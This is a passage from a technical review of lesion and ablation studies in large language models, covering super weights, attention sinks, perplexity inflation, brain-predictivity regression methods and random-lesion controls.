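4. In later layers, attention heads direct much of their attention to the token with these extreme values. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

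To test the first step, Li, Jiang and colleagues prevented the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it. That token also became a sink. Amplifying the variation in its values had the same effect, but simply making its vector longer did not.

Attention to the sink seems to give each head a nearly constant default contribution. When Sun and colleagues trained models with an explicit constant built into attention, the models did not develop massive activations. The evidence is mixed on whether removing a super weight ruins a model by abolishing the sink, so that attention spills onto other tokens and mixes in irrelevant content. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, Wesel (2025) found that removing super weights from one Qwen3 model reduced attention to the first token. But according to Wesel, the paper that introduced super weights describes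 them as unrelated to attention sinks.

Not every model has weights like this, or at least not ones that are easy to find. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights of five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-7B it went from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, which had no published coordinates, they zeroed the largest weights instead and found no measurable effect. Size is a poor guide to which weights are super weights, so these models may still have some.

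The evidence is also mixed for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, presented at ICLR in 2026, identifies a very small number of experts that are vital to such models. Wesel zeroed candidate super weights in several models of this type, and only the Qwen3 model stopped producing coherent text.

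This matters for the brain-alignment study because the detailed mechanism was found in LLaMA2, while the perplexity of 3.79 million was measured in Qwen2.5-7B. The core lesion may have zeroed similar weights in Qwen2.5-7B, but nobody seems to have checked. Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect in some models, including a small Qwen2.5.

### Missing information and false signals

Sun and colleagues also replaced the massive activations with their averages over many texts. Perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47 in the 7B model and 4.88 in the 13B model. An average contains no information about the current sentence, so later layers cannot have been getting anything important about it from the massive activations. Those layers needed only the usual large number, and replacing it with zero ruined their computation.

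This is an extreme case of what Li and Janson call spoofing, the insertion of false information. They attribute to spoofing any damage beyond that of the best constant, whether the replacement is zero or random. A random replacement cannot do less damage on average than the best constant, because its expected damage is an average over the constants it might take. Replacing massive activations with their mean does almost no damage, so nearly all the damage from zeroing them is spoofing.

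Spoofing can also change which parts of a model look important. On their name-completion task, Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful replacement, which inserted values from a run of the same sentence with different names. This changed only the information about the names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and only 0.590 for zeroing. A researcher who zeroes components may therefore misrank them as well as overestimate their importance.

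The same reasoning extends to single weights. A weight θ multiplies an incoming value x and passes the product on. If m is the average of x, the product has two parts:

θ × x = θ × m + θ × (x − m)

The first part is the same for every input, the second varies with the text, and zeroing the weight removes both. To delete only the information, an experimenter could add θ × m back as a constant, the equivalent of mean ablation for a weight. This would be harder for a super weight. Neuron 7890 is hugely active at the first token and nearly inactive elsewhere, so a single average over all tokens would be wrong everywhere, and the first token would need a separate constant. Cui and colleagues describe only zeroing, so it is unclear how much of their model's collapse came from missing constants.

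Resetting the normalisation weight in LLaMA2-13B is an even purer example. The reset changed the scale of one coordinate out of 5,120, without removing any connection or erasing any information, and the model could no longer process Chinese.

### Worse than guessing

Like the lesioned Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA2 predicted text worse than uniform guessing after core lesions. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of 10.4 nats.

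| Model and lesion | Test language | Perplexity | Loss in nats | Loss of uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, top 1% | English | 3,792,673 | 15.15 | about 11.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B, top 1% | English | 4,244,070 | 15.26 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B, top 1% | Chinese | 254,772,480 | 19.36 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B, top 3% | Arabic | 127,208 | 11.75 | 10.4 |

The output step of a transformer makes it easy for a damaged model to be confident and wrong. Models like LLaMA2 and Qwen2.5 rescale the last hidden state to a standard size before turning it into probabilities. They do this even when damage has left the hidden state pointing in a meaningless direction, so the model can remain about as confident as before while favouring the wrong tokens.

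The limited evidence on what collapsed models output fits this. According to Apple, removing a super weight makes stopwords (common words such as "the" and "and") much more likely and words with more content less likely. Wesel found that the damaged Qwen3 model was 16 percentage points more likely to end its message.

Some of the perplexity inflation therefore comes from misplaced confidence rather than lost knowledge. Giving every token equal probability would lower the lesioned Qwen2.5-7B's loss to 11.9 nats without adding any knowledge. That would remove 3.2 of the 13.2 nats that the lesion added, or about a quarter.

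It also means that perplexities beyond this point are a poor measure of how much a model has lost. In LLaMA2-7B, removing the top 3% left Chinese perplexity at 295,356, far below the 255 million that Zhang and colleagues reported after removing 1%. The test texts may have differed, but hardly by enough to explain a factor of more than 800. The larger lesion presumably damaged the model's Chinese at least as much, but perplexity may have been lower because the model made its wrong predictions with less confidence.

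### What 2,000 samples brought back

If the core region stored LLaMA2's knowledge of language, a model without it should have to relearn its languages. Zhang and colleagues tested this by zeroing the top 1% of weights in LLaMA2-7B and then training the model on posts from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They kept the zeroed weights at zero in one version and let them change along with the rest in the other. They then tested both versions on other Chinese text and on English web text.

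| Chinese training samples | Chinese, zeros fixed | Chinese, zeros free | English, zeros fixed | English, zeros free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 254,772,480 | 254,772,480 | 4,244,070 | 4,244,070 |
| 2,000 | 674 | 6.05 | 158,431 | 14.4 |
| 50,000 | 9.13 | 6.18 | 12,455 | 31.6 |
| 200,000 | 6.25 | 5.60 | 5,302 | 449 |

2,000 samples were enough to restore both languages when the weights were free to change. For comparison, a model that had lost the lowest-scoring 1% of its weights started with perplexities of 6.45 in Chinese and 14.0 in English.

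The model could not have relearned English from 2,000 Chinese posts, so nearly all of its English must have survived in the other 99% of its weights, though the lesion had made it unusable. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a similar result for a core made up of the weights that had changed least, relative to their size, during further training. Disturbing 5% of the weights chosen this way raised English perplexity to 36,518, and training on 2,000 Chinese samples brought it back to 13.9.

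Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that the region "encodes multilingual linguistic competence". They point to the version with fixed zeros, where Chinese eventually recovered but English did not. In their view, the rest of the model had to relearn the basic rules of language from Chinese text, so these rules were biased towards Chinese.

That comparison is partly confounded, because training only on Chinese makes a model forget English even without a core lesion. English perplexity also rose to 488 after 200,000 samples in the model that had lost only its least important weights. But forgetting cannot explain the whole effect, because after 50,000 samples that model's perplexity was 29, against 12,455 for the model with fixed zeros. Losing the weights at those positions clearly does damage that the other weights cannot easily compensate for.

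But weights can be hard to replace without storing much knowledge. The model's quick recovery suggests that what it relearned was fairly simple and common to both languages. The constants that later layers depend on would fit that description. An easy check would be whether the massive activations returned along with the model's English, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report this.

The repair also does not show that everything survived. Perplexity on web text depends mostly on common words and constructions, so a model could lose rare facts or unusual grammar and still score 14.4. The core may also have contained a small amount of general linguistic machinery that training quickly restored.

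OLMo-7B provides further evidence that a model can keep knowledge after it loses the ability to predict text. When Subramanian and colleagues removed its super weights, its perplexity rose by a factor of more than 4,000. It still answered 60.5% of the questions in a four-choice science test correctly, down from 73.3%, where guessing would have scored 25%. The damaged model often still ranked the correct answer as the most likely of the four. The smaller OLMo-1B fell to 27%, so this doesn't happen in every model.

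The same researchers found that training a model's vital weights can be a poor way to teach it something new. When they trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, which they treated as super weights, accuracy fell to chance. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

A bad result in a lesion study can mean that the model has lost knowledge or that it can no longer use it. Sentence classifiers and brain regressions both take the model's embeddings as input, so they can fail even if the weights still contain the relevant knowledge. Retraining the lesioned models of Cui and colleagues could help to tell these cases apart. If brief training on Chinese alone restored the models' ability to predict English listeners' brain activity, it would be hard to argue that the core lesion had removed the English features those predictions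 depend on.

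## How far brain predictivity depends on language-modelling competence

If every model that predicts text badly also predicts the brain badly, a drop in brain predictivity after a core lesion provides little evidence about any particular feature. Researchers can test for this relationship without lesions by comparing brain predictivity across models that differ in how well they predict text.

Perplexity can't affect the brain score directly, because the regression uses only the embeddings. Suppose someone shuffled the probabilities computed from the embeddings, so that "dog" received the probability meant for "seventeen", and so on through the vocabulary. Perplexity would become enormous, but the embeddings and the brain predictivity would stay the same. Any link between competence and brain predictivity must therefore come from the earlier computations, which produce embeddings that are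 useful for both.

### Better predictors of text

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models, from fixed word vectors to large transformers, on three sets of brain recordings. The recordings came from people who read short passages, read separate sentences or listened to stories. They divided each model's correlation with the recordings by a noise ceiling, which estimates the highest correlation any predictor could reach with such noisy data. To measure next-word prediction, they trained a linear classifier on each model's last-layer embeddings to choose the next word of a Wikipedia text from a vocabulary of 50,000.

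Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the three datasets. Performance on the other language tasks tested did not significantly predict brain fit. But next-word prediction accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in brain fit between models (0.44² = 0.19), and these models also differed in size, design and training data.

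Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, removed some of these differences. They trained dozens of small transformers on the same Wikipedia text, saved each at 100 points in training, and compared the saved versions with fMRI recordings of about 100 people reading Dutch sentences. Word-prediction accuracy correlated with brain fit at 0.57 overall, 0.63 for output layers and 0.81 for middle layers. It was the most important factor in a statistical model that also included amount of training, layer and architecture.

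Among the transformers that predicted a word from the words before it, however, brain fit peaked when word-prediction accuracy was 32%. The most accurate ones reached 46% and fitted the fMRI data significantly worse.

Neither study shows that prediction itself makes a model's embeddings resemble brain activity. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* points out that a model has to capture parts of speech, the topic and which words refer to the same thing to predict the next word well. The brain presumably needs much of this information too to understand a story. If so, a lesioned model's lost competence is a collection of lost features, and a lesion study has to establish whether the lesion removed one of them or nearly all.

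### Brain fit levels off early in training

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through 34 checkpoints (saved copies) over about 300 billion tokens of training. They measured how well 128 units from each checkpoint predicted five sets of brain recordings, choosing units that responded more to sentences than to a control such as lists of non-words. Fixing the number of units kept larger models from giving the regression more coordinates. Under this constraint, larger models did not predict the brain better, and average scores declined from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 6.9-billion one.

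Brain predictivity hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens of training. It then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and stayed roughly level or declined for the remaining 97% of training. It correlated strongly with the loss up to about 2 billion tokens, but the correlation weakened after that as the models kept getting better at predicting text.

The researchers also compared two kinds of competence. Formal competence is knowledge of linguistic rules, which they measured with two collections of grammar tests. Functional competence is the use of language to deal with the world, which they measured with six tests of factual knowledge and of social, physical and common-sense reasoning. Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion training tokens, while functional competence kept growing. Across checkpoints, formal competence predicted brain predictivity significantly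 better than functional competence did (p < 0.002).

They checked the later part of this pattern in another model, SmolLM2-360M, whose public checkpoints start at 250 billion tokens. From there to 4 trillion tokens, its average brain score stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 of the noise ceiling, while its functional score rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.57.

Brain predictivity depends on competence over only part of the range and plateaus among good models. If lesions followed the same curve, a lesion that slightly raised a good model's loss should barely affect brain predictivity, and a clear drop would be hard to attribute to lost competence. The core-lesioned Qwen2.5-7B is far from this plateau, because it predicts text worse than uniform guessing, which is about where an untrained model starts.

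### Holding next-word prediction constant

A stricter test is to change brain predictivity while next-word prediction stays the same. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried this with three versions of GPT-2 and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They combined two manipulations:

1. They scrambled the order of the words in each 20-word stretch of text before giving it to the model. This leaves information about single words intact, but damages next-word prediction and anything that depends on several words together.
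2. They trained a copy of the model a little further on other parts of the chapter. This improved both next-word prediction and brain predictivity on the held-out part.

They chose a tuned copy for which scrambling raised the loss by about as much as it did for the original. They then compared how much brain predictivity scrambling cost each model. Single-word information is the same before and after scrambling, so the cost has two parts:

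cost = part due to worse prediction + part due to other information

If the first part is equal for both models, subtracting one model's drop from the other's leaves only a difference in other information, such as phrase structure. In all three versions of GPT-2, the tuned model had the larger drop in two of the eight language regions examined, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus.

The result for the inferior frontal gyrus (p = 0.027) was no longer significant after correction for testing several regions. The effect also shrank as the models got larger.

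The subtraction assumes that brain predictivity falls linearly as loss rises. Merlin and Toneva found a correlation of 0.61 between the two, so a linear fit accounts for only about 37% of the variance. Suppose scrambling raises the original model's loss from 3.5 to 5.0 nats and the tuned model's from 3.2 to 4.7. If brain predictivity fell most steeply between 3.2 and 3.5, the tuned model would lose more predictivity even if only loss mattered. But in the training curves of AlKhamissi and colleagues, brain predictivity flattens at low loss. A curve of that shape would make the tuned model lose less, so it would not explain a larger drop in the tuned model.

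A simpler comparison in the same experiment supports the same conclusion. The tuned model predicted the next word better with scrambled input than the original did with normal input, yet it predicted brain activity less accurately.

In a later experiment, Merlin and Toneva (*When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, 2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly. They attached a second output to BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, which learned to predict fMRI activity from the last layer. During training they reversed the sign of the gradient that this output sent back into the model, so each update made the embeddings less useful for predicting brain activity. Training on the usual language-modelling objective at the same time kept the models working. Control models received the same training, but with the brain images in shuffled order.

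For BERT with the *Harry Potter* recordings, the models for six of the eight participants had significantly lower brain predictivity than their controls but did not differ significantly in language modelling. The main comparison included only these six. This is evidence that brain predictivity doesn't simply follow loss, although a non-significant difference on one chapter doesn't prove that each model and its control were equally good at language modelling.

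Merlin and Toneva also trained classifiers on the models' embeddings for more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. Overall, the control models outperformed the misaligned models more often than the reverse. The difference narrowly missed significance for GPT-2 with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for GPT-2 with a second set of recordings, where the training had lowered brain predictivity less. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. For lesion studies, the more direct implication is that two models with similar losses can differ in how much linguistic information their embeddings contain.

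### Sentence length, position and shuffled splits

Models with no language-modelling competence can still predict some brain activity. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained models reached about half the brain predictivity of trained ones. In Caucheteux and King's fMRI data, the average correlation was 0.019 for untrained networks, about 40% of the 0.048 for a middle layer of a trained transformer. Cui and colleagues' core-lesioned models also kept about 40% of their brain predictivity.

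The datasets and measures differ, so the close match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that the core lesion reduced brain predictivity to roughly that of an untrained network. A general loss of what the models had learned would be enough to explain a drop of this size.

Untrained networks may contribute only very simple information to predictions of brain activity. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, concentrating on the one in which people read short passages. They found that adding an untrained GPT2-XL to two features, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage, did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel after correction for multiple tests.

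The embeddings of an untrained network happen to reflect both a sentence's position in the text and its length. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position, so sentences at the same position get similar embeddings. Its feed-forward blocks also tend to push the average of the hidden state above zero, even with random weights, so if researchers sum the vectors of all the words in a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals.

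Feghhi and colleagues also found that how researchers split the data can inflate brain scores. Earlier studies of the passage dataset assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage often ended up in different sets. Because fMRI activity changes slowly, a regression can score well just by using the fact that a test sentence came from the same passage as certain training sentences.

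A predictor that contained no language gave similar vectors to neighbouring moments within a passage and unrelated vectors to different passages. With shuffled splits, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. Keeping whole passages together nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the layer scores from the two kinds of split.

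This weakens Schrimpf and colleagues' correlation of 0.44, because part of it may reflect how well each model's activations identify which passage a sentence came from. The link between competence and brain fit remains, because AlKhamissi and colleagues still found the early rise when they kept each topic or story segment entirely in either the training or the test data. This leak should be small in the core-lesion experiment, where Cui and colleagues tested each regression on a complete ten-minute run.

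When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors explained most of the trained GPT2-XL's brain score. Word senses and sentence structure added only a little, so a lesion that removed only grammar could not lower the score much on that dataset. This seems at odds with AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that brain fit follows grammatical competence. However, models may learn word meanings at about the same time as grammar, and comparing training checkpoints can't easily separate the two. Sentence structure may also play a larger role when people listen to a whole book than when they read passages of three or four sentences.

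### From damage to a lower score

A lesion can lower the brain score by changing the embeddings in several ways. Fitting a new regression to the lesioned model would remove the effect of some of these changes on the score, but not others.

| Change in the embeddings | Can a new linear map repair it? |
|---|---|
| Coordinates change places or rotate | Yes |
| Every embedding shifts by the same vector | Yes, if the regression has an intercept |
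| All variation shrinks by the same factor | Yes, if the experimenter chooses the penalty anew |
| Useful variation shrinks more than the rest | Partly |
| A few huge, fluctuating values swamp the others | Rarely |
| Information survives only in nonlinear form | No, but a nonlinear map might |
| Different inputs get the same embedding | No |
| Word-rate or position signals vanish | No, but the experimenter can add them separately |

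The ridge penalty explains why shrinkage matters. If a direction in the embedding space is uncorrelated with the others, ridge regression keeps this share of the contribution that an ordinary regression would give it:

share kept = s² / (s² + λ)

s² is the sum of squared embedding values along that direction, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With s² = 900 and λ = 100, the regression keeps 90%. If a lesion makes the values ten times smaller, s² falls to 9 and the share to 8%. If all directions have shrunk equally, lowering λ to 1 restores the 90%. But if thousands of useless directions have kept their original size, lowering λ also lets the regression fit noise along them. This would be a serious problem with fewer training scans than weights, as in the audiobook experiment.

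The same reasoning applies to collapsed geometry, where the embeddings of all words become nearly identical. The small remaining differences might still contain everything the regression needs, even if a plot shows no visible structure. But they might also be too small for the computer to record. Large models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which representable numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart. If a lesion pushes a coordinate to around 100 for every word, differences of 0.1 between words are lost in rounding, and no regression can recover them.

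One very large coordinate can swamp the others before the regression is fitted, when the model rescales its last hidden state to a standard size. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 2,000 and the other 4,095 have values of about 1. The root-mean-square size of the vector is about 31, so rescaling shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.03. If the large value is the same for every token, the ordinary coordinates shrink by the same factor each time, and a new regression can compensate. If it varies from token to token, the model divides each token's vector by a different number, which a fixed set of weights can't undo.

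Averaging the embeddings within each scan, as Cui and colleagues did, makes this worse. If one token's embedding is far larger than the rest, it dominates the average, and the regression cannot then give the other tokens more weight.

Averaging the vectors in each scan also removes information about word rate, the number of words spoken per scan, which probably influences brain activity in anyone listening to speech. If a lesioned model gives every token the same vector, summing the vectors in each scan produces a total that still grows with the number of words, so the model would predict some brain activity. Averaging them gives every scan the same vector, so the model would predict nothing. How much predictivity survives a severe lesion may therefore depend partly on whether the researchers sum or average the vectors.

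Position is probably a smaller issue for the models that Cui and colleagues lesioned. LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral encode position through rotations inside the attention blocks, whereas GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that an untrained transformer with added position vectors predicted brain responses better than one with rotations.

Experimenters could control for word rate and position by including both as separate predictors for the intact and the lesioned model. They could also fit a linear map from the lesioned model's embeddings to the intact model's on new text, which requires no brain data. If the map reconstructed the intact model's embeddings well, most of the information would have survived the lesion in a form that a regression can use.

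### Deleting a property from the embeddings

Another approach leaves the model intact, so its perplexity cannot change. Researchers extract the model's embeddings, delete the information about one property from the extracted copy, and then fit the brain regression.

Oota, Gupta and Toneva ran this kind of experiment in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (NeurIPS 2023). They used BERT and fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to a story, and deleted six properties one at a time: sentence length, the depth of the syntactic tree, its top-level constituents, tense, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was singular or plural.

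For each property they fitted a ridge regression that predicted the embedding from the property's label, and subtracted the prediction:

new embedding = embedding − θ × label

Suppose one coordinate has the values 3 and 1 for two words with singular subjects, and 1 and −1 for two words with plural subjects. If the labels are +1 for singular and −1 for plural, θ is 1. The new values are 2 and 0 for both pairs of words, so the coordinate no longer distinguishes singular from plural subjects.

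Oota and colleagues checked the deletion by training classifiers on the embeddings. In BERT's seventh layer, accuracy fell from 96% to 50% for subject number (singular or plural), which is chance level for two classes, and from 78% to 41% for tree depth, which had three classes. Deleting any of the six properties significantly lowered brain predictivity. The two syntactic properties best explained why brain predictivity peaks in the middle layers. GPT-2 gave similar results.

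These findings support a role for syntax that a collapse of the model can't explain. They differ from Feghhi and colleagues' conclusion that structure adds only a little. However, a statistically significant drop can be small, and the two studies used different models and recordings.

Oota and colleagues got similar results with iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It trains a linear classifier to detect the property, finds the direction w in the embedding space that the classifier relies on, and removes that direction from every embedding e:

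new e = e − (w · e / w · w) × w

It then trains a new classifier on what is left, removes that classifier's direction too, and continues until no linear classifier can detect the property. This removes more information than subtracting a label's effect. In the example above, it would set the coordinate to zero for all four words, which also erases the difference between the two singular words.

Projection needs controls because it can delete more than its target. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed two in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), which used projection to test which properties a language model needs to predict words. One control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this does as much harm as removing the property's directions, the effect has little to do with the property. But a random direction usually contains only a small share of the variation in the embeddings,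 and the directions a classifier finds may contain much more, so removing equal numbers does not guarantee equal damage.

The other control tests selectivity by giving the model the correct labels for the deleted property and retraining its last step. If performance recovers, the loss of the property was enough to explain the damage. The equivalent in a brain study is to add the labels to the regression as an extra predictor. This would be informative after projection but not after Oota and colleagues' subtraction, which removed only a multiple of the label. A regression that receives the label again can rebuild the original embedding exactly, so recovery is almost guaranteed.

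*Amnesic Probing* also shows why unchanged perplexity offers limited reassurance. It passes the edited embeddings to the model's output step, and the word predictions can get worse. In a brain study, only the regression receives the edited copy, so the results don't show whether the edit has also made the embeddings useless for predicting text. Passing edited last-layer embeddings through the output step would measure this.

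The most serious objection is that deleting one property also deletes part of every property that correlates with it. In the story Oota and colleagues used, subject number and object number correlated at 0.64. If a coordinate encoded only object number, deleting subject number would still remove about 41% of the coordinate's variance (0.64²). A drop in brain predictivity could then come from either property. The selectivity control doesn't help, because restoring the labels also restores whatever correlates with them.

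Oota and colleagues reduced the correlations between sentence length, tree depth and top constituents by regrouping the classes of each property so that particular classes occurred together less often. Most of the remaining correlations were weak. But researchers can only do this for properties they have labelled. Deeper trees may coincide with rarer words, slower speech or more dramatic moments in the story, in which case deleting tree depth would also remove some information about these.

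Deleting information from the embeddings shows whether it helps to predict the brain, but not which parameters produce it, so deletion can't replace a lesion. It can, however, test an explanation of a lesion's effect. Cui and colleagues found that the core lesion destroyed the separation between languages along with brain predictivity. To test whether the first loss caused the second, one could delete language identity from the intact model's embeddings by moving the three language clusters to the same centre. This should not change the brain scores. Each listener heard the story in one language, so the move shifts all the embeddings in that listener's regression by the same vector, and an intercept absorbs the shift. The lost distance between the clusters therefore cannot itself explain the lower brain predictivity, and the lesion must also have damaged the differences between embeddings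 within each language.

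## Random lesions of equal size as a control

A lesion damages the model, unlike deleting a property from a copy of its embeddings, so a lesion study needs another damaged model for comparison. Most studies make one by zeroing the same number of weights or units, chosen at random. If the targeted lesion lowers an outcome more than the random one does, the difference must depend on which parts were removed, since both lesions removed the same number.

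A random lesion of equal size matches only the number of weights removed, and the damage to the model's competence can still differ greatly. When Zhang and colleagues lesioned the top-scoring 3% of LLaMA2-7B's weights, Arabic perplexity rose from 6.77 to 127,208, an increase in loss of 9.8 nats. Zeroing a random 3% raised perplexity only to 7.9, an increase of about 0.15 nats. The randomly lesioned model will do better on nearly any test, from grammar to brain predictivity.

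The random control therefore rules out the idea that zeroing any 3% of the weights would have had the same effect. Perplexity inflation suggests a different explanation, that any lesion this damaging would have had it, and the control doesn't rule that out.

Scattered random lesions tend to be mild because their effects are spread thinly. A unit adds up thousands of inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose these contributions are independent, similar in size and zero on average. Removing a random share q of them then removes the same share of the sum's variance, so the typical error, relative to the typical size of the sum, is

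relative error = √q

This is 10% for a 1% lesion and 17% for a 3% lesion. Every unit becomes slightly noisy, but none stops working entirely. Zhang and colleagues' top-scoring weights clustered in particular rows and columns of the matrices, so zeroing them removes much of the input or output of a few coordinates. A fairer control would at least zero whole rows and columns chosen at random.

### Language-selective units and gibberish

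Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by comparing the brain's responses to sentences and to lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network* (NAACL 2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this comparison to 18 language models. They zeroed the 1% of units whose responses to sentences most exceeded their responses to non-words. The models' scores on language benchmarks dropped sharply, and samples of their writing turned into gibberish. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

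This contrast is better evidence than it would be for Zhang and colleagues' core region, whose weights they chose for their effect on prediction. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by what they respond to, so the model might have performed well without them.

Still, gibberish could result from either a general breakdown or the loss of a language system. A language model can show its abilities only through text, so if a lesion scrambles its last hidden states, it will write nonsense in reply to a sum, a chess problem or a question about French verbs. Some people with severe aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) can still do sums and play chess, which is a large part of the case for a separate language system in the brain. Gibberish from a model provides no comparable evidence that its other abilities survived.

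The comparison with random units doesn't show that the selected units are devoted to language either. Lists of non-words are strange input for a language model, so a unit that the model depends on for any familiar text might respond more to sentences than to non-words without being devoted to language. A random 1% would include few units of this kind. A more informative control would lesion units that the model depends on just as heavily but that respond equally to sentences and non-words.

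### Sorting the failures by kind

Two lesions that lower a benchmark score equally may still produce different errors. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) recorded the errors of lesioned models with the Text Aphasia Battery, a set of prompts and scoring rules adapted from a clinical test. The battery tests writing connected text, understanding words and sentences, and repeating phrases. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, straying off topic or getting stuck in repetition.

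Each lesion affected one weight matrix in one layer. Each layer has seven such matrices: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block, and the gate, up and down matrices of the feed-forward block. Roll and colleagues zeroed each weight in the chosen matrix with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They did this in five models of about a billion parameters each. They compared attention lesions with feed-forward lesions only where the model, layer and severity were the same.

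This design equates the share of weights removed, so the number removed depends on the size of the matrix. In Llama 3.2-1B, one of the five models, an up matrix has 16.8 million weights and a key matrix about 1 million, which means that a lesion of equal severity removes 16 times as many weights from the up matrix. Yet across all the models, responses averaged 1.445 symptoms after feed-forward lesions and 1.350 after attention lesions, a difference of only 7%. The number of weights removed was evidently a poor predictor of harm.

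The same lesion can also harm some models much more than others. Instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) showed 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions. Removing a component from a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters produced no detectable symptoms.

Feed-forward lesions shifted the models towards vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and to the symptoms classed as phonological in the battery. Roll and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom frequencies. It was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), and rose to 8.05 points when the lesions removed the entire matrix.

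The difference is reliable but small. A distance of 3.73 would arise if a single symptom were 3.73 points more common after one type of lesion and all the others were equally common. The difference held when the researchers compared only lesions that had caused similar numbers of symptoms, so it isn't just that one type is more destructive. It also held with a different scoring model, although some of the details for single symptoms did not.

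These results show that lesions can cause different kinds of damage, not just different amounts, which a single accuracy score or perplexity value would not reveal. They don't show that the function of feed-forward blocks is to handle meaning and that of attention is to handle fluency. Roll and colleagues treat the symptoms as the outcome of a stress test, not as a description of what the lesioned component normally does.

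### Six random layers against six attention layers

Random lesions are not always less damaging than targeted ones. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) lesioned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small 24-layer model. Six of its layers use ordinary attention, which gives each token access to every earlier one. The other 18 use linear attention, which uses less compute and keeps a running summary of the text so far. They removed a layer by passing its input straight on as its output, which also removed the layer's feed-forward block.

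Removing all six attention layers raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, 66 times as high. Taken at face value, this means the attention layers are less important than a typical set of six layers.

But the average comes from five random draws, and one of them dominates it. That draw included layer 0, the first in the model, and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, less than the 625 after removing the attention layers. So most of the evidence that random lesions do more harm comes from one layer in one draw, and Borobia and colleagues advise caution because of the high variance.

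Averaging the loss instead of the perplexity would have reduced the problem. The draw with layer 0 has a loss of 12.2 nats. The other four have a mean perplexity of 350, so their mean loss can't exceed the logarithm of 350, or 5.9 nats, because the mean of the logarithms of several numbers is never greater than the logarithm of their mean. The mean loss over all five draws is then at most 7.1 nats, equivalent to a perplexity of about 1,250. This is twice the figure for the attention layers, whereas averaging the perplexity gives 66 times that figure.

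Layer 0 is a linear-attention layer, so the targeted lesion could not have included it. A random draw of six of the 24 layers includes it a quarter of the time. The random control therefore differed from the targeted lesion in the position of the layers as well as their type, and position seems to have mattered more.

The accuracy results from the same experiment show another way a random control can fail. The intact model averaged 48% on five benchmarks. It averaged 21.0% without its attention layers and 20.6% without six random layers (over three draws). Several of these tests offer four options, so a model would get roughly 20% by guessing. Accuracy can't distinguish between two models that both score near chance, so the similar averages don't show that the lesions are equally harmful.

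### Why a few draws mislead

Suppose that every draw with layer 0 gives a perplexity of 204,370 and every draw without it gives 350. The chance that none of five draws includes layer 0 is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so about one research team in four would have reported a random average of 350 and concluded that the attention layers matter more than a typical set of six. About another quarter would have drawn layer 0 exactly twice and reported an average of about 82,000.

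The problem is different for lesions of single weights. A random lesion that removes a share q of the weights has a probability q of including any given one. If the model has m critical weights, the chance of removing at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If a model has one super weight, a random lesion of 1% of its weights has a 1% chance of including it. Nearly every draw will miss it and the results will look consistent, so researchers may conclude that random lesions of this size are harmless. But a lesion that targets the weights with the highest importance scores is likely to include the super weight.

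| Share removed at random | Chance of including one critical part | Draws needed for a 95% chance of including it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 299 |
| 3% | 3% | 99 |
| 25% | 25% | 11 |

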